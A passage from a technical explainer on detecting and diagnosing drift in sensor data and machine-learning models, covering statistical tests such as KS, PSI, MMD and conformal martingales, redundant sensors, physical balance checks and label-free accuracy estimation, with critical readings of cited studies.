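| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

These scores are poor, partly because each run contained only one change, so a few false alarms were enough to make precision low. Gradual changes were harder still. DDM detected 69% to 89% of them, depending on the kind, but only 4% to 8% of its alarms were correct, so an operator would have had to investigate 12 to 25 alarms to find one real change.

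CUSUM's result also depended heavily on the model it monitored. When the researchers relabelled a class in electricity-market data, CUSUM's F1 was 0.60 with one group of trees and zero with an Adaptive Random Forest. The zero fits what Minato and colleagues found, but self-correction is probably not the whole explanation, because CUSUM scored only 0.01 with online bagging, a simpler group of trees that does not replace its members.

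The benchmark is a weak guide to sensor drift. Its artificial changes don't include a slowly growing offset, and every label arrives immediately. Shuffling the data removes the correlation in time that causes many false alarms in practice, and it also removed the three years of real ageing from the gas-sensor data.

Minato and colleagues tested detectors on an optical sensor's recordings of flying insects, kept in their original order. On a stream with one gradual change, the Page-Hinkley test raised 7 alarms when it monitored a single tree and 86 when it monitored the adaptive forest. They attribute the extra alarms to noise, which led the forest to replace good trees with untrained ones that caused bursts of errors. ADWIN detected nearly every change in the simulated series with the same kind of forest, but its F1 score on this stream was 0.06.

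## How is drift detected when the correct answers are missing?

Most sensors in the field keep producing readings, but operators never get correct answers to check predictions against. They can still look for drift by testing whether recent readings could plausibly come from the same distribution as a reference sample taken when the system was working well. A sensor offset shifts the whole distribution of readings, so this test can reveal it.

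Comparing inputs cannot reveal a change that doesn't affect them, such as the new windows in the heated building. It can also miss a sensor offset if the weather cancels it out. If a thermometer starts to read 2 °C too high in a winter that is 2 °C colder than usual, the readings look normal.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of these methods, explains that no test is guaranteed to catch every drift, because detecting a small enough change takes more data than anyone has. Designers therefore usually set the false alarm rate and accept that the test will miss some drift.

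### One sensor at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or KS test, compares two samples from a single sensor. Let F(u) be the share of reference readings at or below u, and G(u) the same share for recent readings. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

D = max over u of |F(u) − G(u)|

With a large reference sample and n independent recent readings, D exceeds a limit of about 1.36/√n in 5% of cases without drift. If winter temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 °C and the thermometer gains an offset of 2 °C, the true gap is 0.13. The limit falls to that value at about 100 independent readings.

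Independent readings are hard to get from a physical process. If the correlation between one hour's temperature and the next is 0.95, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, then the 168 readings in a week estimate the average about as precisely as five independent ones would. A drift test that treats all 168 as independent will raise alarms about ordinary spells of weather.

Very large samples make the test too sensitive. A sensor that reports every second produces 86,400 readings a day, which lowers the limit on D to 0.0046. Even if those readings were independent, the test would flag a shift of 0.07 °C, which makes no difference to the heating. Some engineers therefore set their own limit on D and ignore statistical significance.

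The KS test also misses changes in how sensors relate to each other. If a clock fault makes one of two thermometers report yesterday's temperatures, their hourly readings will differ, but over a month each thermometer's readings will have nearly the same distribution as before.

### The population stability index

The population stability index, or PSI, comes from banking, where analysts use it to check whether current borrowers resemble those in a model's training data. The analyst sorts the values into B bins, often chosen so that each holds an equal share of the reference sample. If bin j holds a share q_j of the reference sample and p_j of the recent one,

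PSI = Σ_j (p_j − q_j) · ln(p_j / q_j)

A common rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 may require a new model. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace these limits to a 1994 book and point out that they do not change with the sample size.

Sample size matters because chance alone makes the recent shares differ from the reference shares. Without drift, n times the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, so

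average PSI without drift ≈ (B − 1)/n

For ten bins and 50 readings, that is 0.18. Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often the PSI reaches 0.25 with ten bins, both without drift and after a moderate shift whose true PSI is 0.1:

| Sample size | No shift | Moderate shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

Even when the shift is real, more data makes an alarm less likely, because the population stability index (PSI) settles near its true value of 0.1, which is below the alarm limit. To detect that shift, an operator needs a limit that depends on the sample size and the number of bins, such as the one Potgieter and colleagues propose.

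The PSI misses any movement within a bin. It also ignores the order of the bins, so readings that move to the next bin count as much as readings that move to the far end of the scale.

### Many sensors together

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares readings from all the sensors at once. It relies on a kernel, k, a function that is close to 1 for two similar sets of readings and close to 0 for very different ones. A common choice is

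k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two sets and σ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. If x and x′ come from the reference sample and y and y′ from the recent one,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Without drift, an old reading resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the three terms cancel except for random variation. To estimate how large the result can get by chance, the program mixes the old and new readings, splits them at random and recalculates, perhaps 100 times.

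With the kernel above and unlimited data, MMD would detect any difference between the distributions. With limited data, it can miss drift in one sensor among many. For 14 independent sensors, each rescaled to a variance of 1, the squared distance between two sets of readings, with one reading per sensor, averages 28. If one sensor shifts by a full standard deviation, the average squared distance between an old set and a new one rises only to 29.

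Another approach is to train a classifier to tell reference readings from recent ones. The program labels the reference readings 0 and the recent ones 1, trains the classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the classifier does no better than guessing (an AUC of about 0.5), the test has found no drift. What the test can find depends on the classifier. A linear one detects shifts in the averages but misses a sensor whose readings have become more scattered around the same average.

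Some inputs make the test useless. A heat meter's running total always increases, so a classifier could perfectly separate any two weeks using that number alone. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, advises removing such inputs before running the test.

Oda also tried a classifier test that uses only the inputs. In simulated data, the test detected a change in the input distribution after 1,000 observations but missed every change that affected only the relation between inputs and answers. Oda's own method, which adds a second classifier that also receives the correct answers, caught those changes. When the answers arrived 1,000 observations late, however, the alarm was delayed by the same amount.

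### Choosing the reference period

In *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024) tried these tests on a simulated water network modelled on part of Limassol, Cyprus, with 29 pressure sensors. Each simulation covered 364 days, with readings every 15 minutes and one leak that began partway through and stayed open.

People use water differently at night, at weekends and in summer, so pressure changes even when there is no leak. When the team compared one day with the next, the method flagged weekends. With windows of two weeks or more, the seasonal change outweighed the leak. They chose to compare one full week with the next, so both samples contained the same daily and weekly cycles.

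With that choice, the classifier tests did best on the smallest leaks, which were 7 mm across. A linear classifier could detect them about five days after they began, while the KS and MMD tests were less reliable. Methods based on a model's prediction errors did little better than chance on small leaks, because the models still predicted the pressures well.

Comparing consecutive weeks works well for these leaks because they began suddenly. It would probably miss slow sensor drift, as an error monitor with a moving baseline does. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier would reveal a full year of drift, though differences in weather between the two years may change the data by as much.

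### Repeated tests and false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one out of 20 comparisons without drift. If a system tests 14 independent features every day, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

In a month without drift, the operator would get false alarms on about 15 days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of daily tests, which gives 0.36% per feature and lowers the daily chance of a false alarm to just under 5%. But the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days is still about 78%. Correcting for all 420 tests in the month would require a level of about 0.012%, at which the tests would miss many real changes.

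If a program tests the latest 100 readings every time a new one arrives, successive tests share 99 readings and usually give the same result. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) explains that the average time to a false alarm is then longer than the test's significance level suggests. An engineer who sets that level to 1 in 1,000 may get far fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 tests, but the detector may also miss most real changes.

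In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Raj Shekhar Singh (2026) measured the false alarms of five detectors over 30 simulated days. Singh drew each day's batch at random from the same census data as the reference, so every alarm was false. In a separate experiment with batches of 200, Singh added a growing error to people's ages over ten days and measured the share of those days with an alarm. LSDD, which is related to MMD, estimates the squared difference between two probability densities.

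| Detector | False-alarm days, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 150 | Batches of 200 | Drift days detected, error up to 5 years | Error up to 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

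The formula for the average PSI explains the alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50. With Singh's ten bins, the average PSI without drift is 0.18, close to the alarm level of 0.2. By the chi-square approximation, each feature has a 35% chance of exceeding that level on a given day, so with 14 features at least one false alarm a day is almost certain. With batches of 200, the average falls to 0.045 and alarms become rare.

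The same approximation predicts only about seven alarm days with batches of 100, and less than one with batches of 150. Rare values in the census data may account for much of the excess. The PSI formula fails when a bin is empty, so programs often replace the zero with a tiny share. If a bin holds 2% of the reference sample but none of the new batch, and the program replaces the zero with 0.01%, that bin alone adds 0.105 to the PSI, about half the alarm level.

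The results for the other detectors are less trustworthy. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the counts in the tables are identical with and without it for KS, LSDD and MMD at every batch size. The corrected significance level is also wrong, since Singh used 0.007 and 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036.

The KS counts are too low for uncorrected tests, which should have produced about 15 alarm days if the features were independent. Dependence between features would lower that number, but is unlikely to lower it to 0.2, so the program probably applied a correction in both versions. LSDD and MMD run one test a day on all the features together, so they need no correction across features. At the 5% level, each should have given about 1.5 alarm days, but their highest count in the tables is 0.6.

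MMD's failure to detect any drift may come from how Singh prepared the data. Singh does not mention rescaling it, and one census column is a sampling weight with values as high as hundreds of thousands. Differences in that column would hide a 20-year difference in age.

Random batches of census records also lack the seasonal patterns and the correlation between neighbouring readings that cause many false alarms in sensor data. The ranking of the other detectors may therefore not apply to sensor data, but the warning about PSI and small batches does, because it follows from the PSI formula.

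### Waiting for several detectors to agree

Requiring several detectors to agree can reduce false alarms. Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, for a test fleet of four driverless vehicles with an automated parking service. They monitored the processor and memory use of the seven programs that run the service on a central server.

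Their system raises an alarm only when three methods agree. The Page-Hinkley test checks each feature for a change in its mean, and a KS test checks for a change in the shape of its distribution. The third method counts outliers, which are combinations of values far from the reference average after allowing for the usual correlations between features.

The team then installed a real software update, and processor use in one program became much more erratic. About ten minutes later, all three methods had detected the change. It made the fleet's fault-detection system less accurate, lowering its F1 score from 0.69 to 0.52.

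However, the published numbers don't fully support the alarm. Under the team's rule, the share of outliers has to double and rise by at least 0.5. It rose from 0.41 to 0.60, which meets neither condition. The starting value is also unexpectedly high. The cut-off should class only about 1% of normal data as outliers, so the reference model seems to have fitted poorly even before the update.

Weiß and colleagues report only this one update and no false-alarm rate, so the benefit of requiring all three detectors to agree remains untested. Requiring agreement delays the alarm until the slowest detector responds, and it also misses more changes. If each detector independently catches 90% of changes, all three will detect only 73% of them. The case also involves computers under changing load, and physical sensors usually drift much more slowly.

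### Monitoring predictions and confidence

An operator can apply the same tests to a model's predictions instead of its inputs. This reduces many features to one number and ignores input changes that don't affect the predictions. In the heated building, a thermometer that reads too high lowers the predictions, but so does warmer weather, even when the predictions are correct.

Opposite shifts in a model's inputs can also cancel out in its predictions. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) warn in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that a bank's average predicted risk may stay the same if one input shifts towards higher risk and another towards lower risk. An analyst who checks only that average would miss both shifts.

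The choice of reference matters for predictions too. In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) simulated four hospitals sharing a model that uses breast scans to predict whether chemotherapy will clear a patient's tumour. They added artificial drift to the predicted probabilities and used KS tests to look for it.

| Monitoring method | Drifting batches detected | Normal batches without an alarm |
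|---|---|---|
| All hospitals pooled | 55% | 93% |
| Each hospital against a shared reference | 90% | 65% |
| Each hospital against its own reference | 86% | 86% |

Pooling predictions probably hid drift at one hospital among normal predictions from the others. A shared reference caused many false alarms, presumably because the hospitals differed before any drift began. But two of the hospitals had only 11 and 14 reference cases, so their results could easily change with other patients. Rafael-Palou and colleagues changed the predictions directly, so the experiment does not show whether alarms would occur when accuracy falls.

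A classifier also outputs a measure of confidence, usually a probability for each possible answer. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is low when one answer gets nearly all the probability and high when several answers get about the same probability. Dirt on a camera lens may raise the entropy by making the model less certain.

A model can also be wrong while reporting high confidence, as Landers's model without a penalty often was on data from ageing gas sensors. A monitor that only checks for falling confidence could miss these errors.

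### Limiting false alarms over the whole period

A conformal test martingale treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The program starts with a wealth of 1. It turns each new input into a score, such as the entropy of the model's prediction, and then finds the score's rank p, the share of reference scores at or below it. Without drift, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Before each input arrives, the program chooses a bet η, and afterwards it multiplies its wealth by

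1 + η · (p − ½)

Without drift, p averages ½, so the multiplier averages 1 and no choice of η increases the wealth in the long run. If drift pushes p up to about 0.9, a bet of η = 1 multiplies the wealth by about 1.4 at each reading, and nine such readings raise it from 1 to about 21.

The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality, a standard result about fair bets, limits the chance of a false alarm to at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. A CUSUM, by contrast, will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. The alarm level is 20 for α = 0.05, while *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses α = 0.001 and therefore a level of 1,000.

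The original method ranks each score among all earlier ones, including those that arrived after the drift began. As drifted scores accumulate, new ones look more normal and the bets stop winning. Ranking scores against a fixed reference sample avoids this, but a small sample may misrepresent normal conditions, and the program could then win bets because of the sampling error, even without drift.

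Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on an earlier solution that charges a fee for every bet. With a fixed reference, the multiplier becomes

1 + κ · (η · (p − ½) − |η| · ε)

where κ is a scaling constant and ε is the possible error in the reference ranks. A simple formula for that error, with n reference scores and a probability δ that the error is larger, is

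ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With δ = 0.05, ε is 0.136 for 100 reference scores and 0.043 for 1,000. The bets can profit only if drift moves the average rank by more than ε. For scores that follow a bell curve, this requires a shift of about 0.49 standard deviations with 100 reference scores and 0.15 with 1,000. If the score were the outdoor temperature itself, with a standard deviation of 6 °C, the program would probably never detect offsets below about 2.9 °C with 100 reference scores or 0.9 °C with 1,000. It would also miss scores that became more scattered without changing their average rank.

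The fee also slowly uses up the wealth during a long stable period, and the program has to win back the loss after drift begins. Liu and colleagues divide the starting wealth among many bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each bettor holds its share as cash until its starting time, so the one that starts just after the drift has lost nothing.

Liu and colleagues tested this on an image classifier's entropy, with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before severe corruption began. The median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier version, and false alarms stayed below 5%. They also prove that some growth in delay is unavoidable, because any detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must require stronger evidence over time. However, the delay need only grow logarithmically with the length of the stable period.

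*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) calculates the exact distribution of the next rank from the ranks so far, which allows fair bets against a fixed reference. Reusing a fixed reference is not enough on its own for a guarantee. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses one, and states that its false-alarm limit has been checked on test data but not proved.

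A method that limits false alarms can still miss harmful drift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports 50 runs of conformal martingales on a change in class proportions that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Even when the change came after a stable period, which made detection easier, only a small fraction of the runs detected it. The paper also notes that these methods generally do not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

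For sensors, the hardest requirement to meet is that scores without drift be independent and come from one fixed distribution, though the original method needs only that their order carry no information. An outdoor thermometer in perfect condition fails this requirement every spring, and the program would correctly report that the readings had changed. A better score might be the residual, the difference between the reading and a value predicted from nearby sensors, because seasonal changes largely cancel out. But the residuals may still be correlated from hour to hour, in which case the guarantee would no longer hold exactly.

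## Can a monitor tell a failing sensor from a changed world?

Suppose a sensor has a gain of 1, so that each reading is the true quantity z plus an offset b and some noise. The average reading is

E[x] = E[z] + b

As in Choi's air-sensor example, a rise in the average can come from either term, and more data doesn't help. For any series of numbers c_t, adding c_t to the true values and subtracting it from the offsets leaves every reading as it was:

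(z_t + c_t) + (b_t − c_t) = z_t + b_t

Two different histories therefore produce the same record, and a test that uses only x must give the same answer for both. An engineer can tell them apart only with information about z or b that the readings don't contain.

Some of that knowledge is easy to obtain. The water in a large tank can't rise a metre in a minute, so a jump of that size must come from the sensor. But slow drift stays well within such limits, and detecting it usually takes a second source of information about z.

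### Duplicate sensors

If two sensors measure the same quantity, subtracting one reading from the other removes it:

x₁ − x₂ = b₁ − b₂ + noise

A change in the world can't cause a lasting gap between two duplicate sensors with the same gain, so a growing gap means that at least one has drifted, though it doesn't show which. Drift that the sensors share doesn't widen the gap, which is a serious problem because duplicates tend to be the same model, installed on the same day in the same place.

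Each PurpleAir unit contains two duplicate particle counters. The counters may have drifted together, which could explain why their readings differed so little in the hot, humid places where their error grew fastest.

In *Characterizing Long-term Wear and Tear of Ion-Selective pH Sensors*, Ohmura, Thürlimann and colleagues (2018) measured shared ageing directly by testing 12 pH sensors over 731 days in a stream of treated urine. On 47 occasions, they put the sensors in solutions of known pH to measure their offsets. Three pairs of commercial sensors, each pair of a different type, ran throughout. After a year, one type had drifted by up to 25 mV and the other two by about 75 mV. Without recalibration, those drifts could make a sensor read 7.4 or 8.3 in water with a true pH of 7.

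Within each of those pairs, the sensors never differed by more than 16.7 mV, or about 0.3 pH units, in the first year. An alarm set for a difference of 0.1 pH units would first have sounded on days 79, 127 and 309. By then the sensors' own offsets were already larger than 0.1 pH units.

Many industrial safety systems rely on such a gap. *Degradation Detection in a Redundant Sensor Architecture* (Kajmakovic, Diwold and colleagues, 2022) describes a common design that compares two sensors continuously and puts the system into a safe state, which may mean a shutdown, if they differ by too much for too long. The paper's own method fits a trend to the gap and predicts when it will reach the limit, so that a technician can come before then. In a two-year record of pH sensors, probably from the same experiment, one pair reached a limit of 25 mV, or about 0.4 pH units, on day 528. The error the two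 sensors shared may have been much larger.

Pairing different types of sensor helps because they seldom drift at the same rate. Ohmura and colleagues found that the gap between two types could indicate the offset of each. If one type drifts steadily by 25 mV a year and the other by 75 mV, the gap reaches 0.1 pH units (5.9 mV) after about six weeks, when the faster-drifting sensor is off by only 9 mV. An engineer who knows both rates can also estimate each offset from the gap, although those rates may not hold in a different liquid.

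### Voting and neighbouring sensors

With three sensors, a program can use the middle reading and flag the sensor that disagrees with the other two. This works as long as no more than one sensor is wrong. If two drift together, the program uses a wrong reading and flags the correct sensor.

A vote among sensors identifies the one that disagrees with the others, which may not be the least accurate. In the Delhi test by Kumar and colleagues, a vote would have correctly flagged the sensor blocked by cobwebs, but the two sensors that agreed read about 80 µg/m³ too high on average.

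Few networks can afford three sensors at every site, so operators also compare each sensor with its neighbours. Regional weather and pollution affect them all, so a lasting change at only one site suggests a faulty sensor. But the change could be real. A new wood stove next door raises the true particle level at one site, and an automatic correction that pulls the reading back towards those of its neighbours would hide the smoke. If a whole network was installed in the same year, the neighbours may also all be drifting in the same direction.

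### Physical laws

The water in a tank can change only by the amount that flows in or out. Cugueró-Escofet, García and colleagues, in *A Methodology and a Software Tool for Sensor Data Validation/Reconstruction*, use this to check sensors in the network that supplies the Barcelona area. They predict each tank's level, x, from its previous level:

x̂(k) = x(k−1) + (Δt/A) · (q_in(k−1) − q_out(k−1))

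Here Δt is the time between readings, A is the tank's area, and q_in and q_out are the metered flows. The program rejects a reading if the residual (the measured level minus the predicted one) is too far from its usual mean, such as more than three standard deviations away.

Suppose 300 m³ of water an hour flows into a tank with an area of 500 m², and the inlet meter reads 2% too high. Over ten minutes the false inflow is 1 m³, which changes the predicted level by 2 mm, too little to notice. Over a day it adds up to 144 m³, or 29 cm. Detecting slow faults therefore requires comparing flows and levels over long periods. Comparisons over short periods also produce many false alarms. The Barcelona network has more than 300 flow and level sensors, which report every ten minutes. If errors were normally distributed and the alarm limits were three standard deviations, checking every reading would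 produce over 100 false alarms a day.

A failed balance has several possible explanations. An inlet meter that reads 6 m³ an hour too high, an outlet meter that reads 6 too low and a leak of 6 m³ an hour all give the same residual. Other faults leave the balance intact. A constant offset in the level sensor appears in both x(k) and x(k−1), so it cancels. If both flow meters read 2% too high, their errors cancel over any day on which the tank ends at its starting level.

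The check also needs all its sensors to work at once. Cugueró-Escofet and colleagues describe a case in which a communication fault cut off a flow meter together with the related sensors needed for the balance, so the software had to fill the gap with a forecast from the meter's own history. Such a forecast is useful for a short outage, but it can't show whether a slow change comes from the meter or the actual flow.

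### Predicting each sensor from the others

If a system has no physical model, a program can learn from past data how its sensors' readings vary together. It then predicts each sensor's reading from the others and monitors the residuals. A sensor fault should disturb the readings of one sensor, while a change in the world should disturb those of several.

Residuals don't cleanly distinguish a faulty sensor from a real change, because a drifting sensor's readings are also used to predict its neighbours' readings. In *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks*, Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2025) therefore search past fault-free records for the nearest set of readings that would not have raised the alarm. If only one sensor's reading differs from that set, that sensor is probably faulty, but if several differ, a leak is more likely.

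They tested the idea on a variant of the simulated Limassol network from the leak tests described earlier. They trained a decision tree on simulated leaks and sensor faults, then used it to classify new ones in a version of the network with different water use and some valves closed. Its F1 score was 0.97 for both leaks and sensor faults. When they gave the tree the raw residuals instead, it recognized only 32% of small leaks and classified the rest as sensor faults. An operator who trusted it would have sent someone to check a pressure gauge while the leak continued. A classifier that compares each event with the most similar past ones did well with either kind of input.

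These scores are probably better than they would be for real drift. Each simulation had only one fault, and a drifting sensor's reading rose until it hit a maximum, which is much easier to notice than a small change over a year.

Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Anomalies in Critical Infrastructure using Model-Based Drift Explanations*, looked for the faulty sensor in another way. Their program runs a classifier test on readings from before and after the drift, then checks which sensor the classifier relies on most. They tried it on the Limassol network and on a simulated power grid with five measuring points. The scores are F1 for identifying the right sensor:

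| Method | Water network | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Largest change in average | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| KS test | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Logistic regression | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Many decision trees | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Logistic regression may have done badly because neighbouring pressures are so closely related that a linear model can spread its weights over many sensors. The power grid was harder for every method except random choice. Vaquet and colleagues explain that its signals were much noisier because each point served a single household, while each point in the water network served several.

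In the experiment, the team assumed that a detector had already found the exact time of the change. The method also doesn't show whether the sensor is at fault. When the team simulated leaks instead, the tree-based versions usually picked out the sensor nearest the leak. Vaquet and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the effect of a leak fades exponentially with distance through the network. So where sensors are far apart, a small leak may noticeably affect only one of them, as a sensor fault would.

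Small offsets are hard to detect from residuals. *One Masked Model is All You Need for Sensor Fault Detection* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.63 for an offset of 0.2 bar in a pressure sensor on an industrial test rig, and 0.90 for an offset of 1 °C in a temperature sensor. The temperature offset was about half of its sensor's normal range, while the pressure offset was a tenth.

Sensor faults that grow slowly are even harder to detect. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) describes a test in which one sensor in a heating and cooling system drifted by 2.5 °C over two days. A standard method, which learns how the sensors usually vary together, flagged only 111 of 1,032 readings. A version that used several models and knowledge of the equipment raised an alarm on the first day.

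A residual can also change for reasons that nobody understands. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) reports that on several ships the gap between measured and predicted motor temperature moved from around 0 to around −7 degrees, although the motors had no fault. The paper treats a sharp rise in temperature within hours as a fault, and a smaller change in either direction that lasts more than a day as drift. This rule is good enough to protect the motor, but it doesn't show whether the drift comes from the thermometer or the cooling.

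In *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift*, Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025) likewise treat chlorine sensor offsets as drift and contamination as an anomaly. With any such rule, slow, steady contamination might be hard to tell from an offset.

### The heating controller again

In the heated building, the room reading and the heating power could not separate an offset in the room thermometer from a mild day. An outdoor thermometer settles it. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the room thermometer's offset:

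b = 21 − 2u − T_out

With u = 7.5, an outdoor reading of 5 °C gives b = 1, and 6 °C gives b = 0. Chahine and Noura, whose work Saad Saoud cites, also study using calculated temperatures, or virtual sensors, to find offsets in systems with feedback.

The calculation relies on the outdoor thermometer, so if that thermometer also has an offset, the formula gives the difference between the two offsets. When both thermometers read 1 °C too high, the result is zero, and the room stays at 20 °C.

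The formula is also valid only if each kilowatt still warms the room by 2 °C. Suppose new windows raise that to 2.5 °C. On a 5 °C day, the power falls to 6.4 kW, and the formula gives an offset of 3.2 °C even though the thermometer is accurate. On a 13 °C day, the power is 3.2 kW and the apparent offset is 1.6 °C. A real offset would be the same on both days, but the apparent offset caused by the windows shrinks as heating power falls. A monitor can therefore distinguish a bad thermometer from better insulation after a few weeks of varied weather.

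### Harmful and harmless drift

Finding the cause of a drift doesn't show whether it does harm. In July the building needs no heat, so an outdoor thermometer that reads 2 °C too high changes every reading but no prediction. New windows don't affect the readings, but they make the predictions less accurate. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that many methods advertised for detecting concept drift can't do so unless the inputs also change.

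Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give an example from outside sensing. They simulated five data faults over twelve weeks for a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. In week 6, customer profiles were missing for a substantial share of records, but restoring the profiles would have improved the predictions very little. Repairing a changed payment code would have helped most. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening records with fresh ones lowered the F1 score.

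Low movement readings from a farm sensor can mean that a cow is lame or that the sensor is undercounting. *Exploring Co-dependency of IoT Data Quality and Model Robustness* (Papst, Schodl and Saukh, 2021) linked indicators of data quality to the performance of models that predict lameness. The indicators could detect shifts in the field, and the approach improved the models' quality on field data by up to 62%. However, better predictions don't prove that the indicators can distinguish a bad sensor from a change in the herd.

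### Estimating accuracy without labels

To judge harm directly, an operator wants to know the model's current accuracy before the correct answers arrive. Several methods estimate it from old labelled records, but each must assume what kind of change has happened.

Importance weighting assumes that the world has changed and the sensor hasn't. It gives each old record a weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

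and calculates the model's weighted average error. Records with readings that have become more common count for more. The result is right if P(y | x) is unchanged and the old records cover all the new readings.

A method based on optimal transport assumes nearly the opposite, that the cases are the same as before and only the way of recording them has changed. It pairs each new reading with an old record so that the total distance across all pairs is as small as possible, then gives the new reading the old record's label.

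Suppose the heating model was exact and outdoor readings are now 2 °C higher than before. If the weather is warmer, the model is still exact. If the thermometer has drifted, every prediction is 1 kW too low. Importance weighting estimates an error of zero in both cases, because every old record has zero error. Optimal transport pairs each new reading with an old one 2 °C lower, keeps the old heat demand, and estimates an error of 1 kW in both cases. Each method assumes one cause, so importance weighting is right only if the weather changed, and optimal transport only if the thermometer drifted.

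Leest and colleagues found the same pattern with their customer data. The numbers are average errors in the estimated F1 score, so lower is better:

| What changed | Assume no loss of accuracy | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the activity records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

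With both changes together, the best estimate came from assuming that nothing had happened, perhaps because the effects partly cancelled.

Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. They assume the link between confidence and accuracy still holds, which is a poor assumption for a model like Landers's without a penalty.

Leest and colleagues propose using logs to identify which data faults have occurred. Their program reproduces those faults in old labelled records, then weights the records to match the current customers, using only variables that the faults didn't affect. When some of the customer data were missing, its estimates of the F1 score had an error of 0.07, compared with 0.10 for importance weighting and 0.16 for optimal transport. For loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no loss of accuracy gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

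In the main tests, the program had exact information about which faults had occurred. A sensor network could similarly log firmware versions, fan speeds and cleaning dates, but the log would not record electrode wear. For gradual ageing, the operator would still need a check against another instrument before using such an estimate.

### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on the diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis can make matters worse.

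| Diagnosis | Response | Risk if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor has drifted | Clean, recalibrate or replace it | Adjusting a sound sensor to match its old average hides a real change |
| The world has changed | Retrain the model if its errors have grown | The model learns the sensor's error, then fails again when someone replaces the sensor |
| The drift is harmless for this model | Record it and keep checking | Another program may depend on the same sensor |
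| The cause is unknown | Use a simpler safe controller, or ask a person to decide | The system runs less efficiently, or staff lose time |

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) suggests running several monitors and treating whichever raises an alarm first as a clue to which part of the system needs attention. Applying every possible remedy after each alarm would take too many resources.

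A fallback controller must not depend on the suspect sensor. If a room thermometer may be faulty, the controller can set the heating from the outdoor thermometer alone. The room temperature will then vary with sunshine and the number of people inside, but a false room reading can no longer make the building cold.

Sometimes the model can run without the sensor. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes a plant model that can cope with gaps in its recent data. When the latest ammonium readings were missing for a short time, its ammonium forecast error rose by 2.2%. In the longest test, with four sensors missing, the error rose by between 2.8% and 9.6%, depending on the quantity. Ignoring a doubtful sensor for a while may therefore add little error, at least if the model has learned to handle missing readings.

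In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) criticize the common approach of having a learned component stop making decisions whenever it detects a shift. They argue for monitoring safety itself and helping the component recover. Their argument is strongest for systems that can't simply stop. A ventilation fan can run at a fixed speed for a week, but a vehicle in traffic needs another way to steer within seconds.

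How long a fallback has to last depends on how soon someone can check the sensor. The wearer of a glucose monitor can check it in a minute with a drop of blood. Ohmura and colleagues estimate that only one maintenance visit a year may be affordable at a small wastewater plant without staff, so the fallback there might have to run for months.

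## Can drifted readings be corrected?

Anyone who knows a sensor's current gain (a) and offset (b) can correct its readings by solving the measurement model, x = a·z + b, for the true value z. To find a and b, a technician compares the sensor's readings with trusted values, such as a reference instrument's readings or the known pH of a solution.

### Two known values

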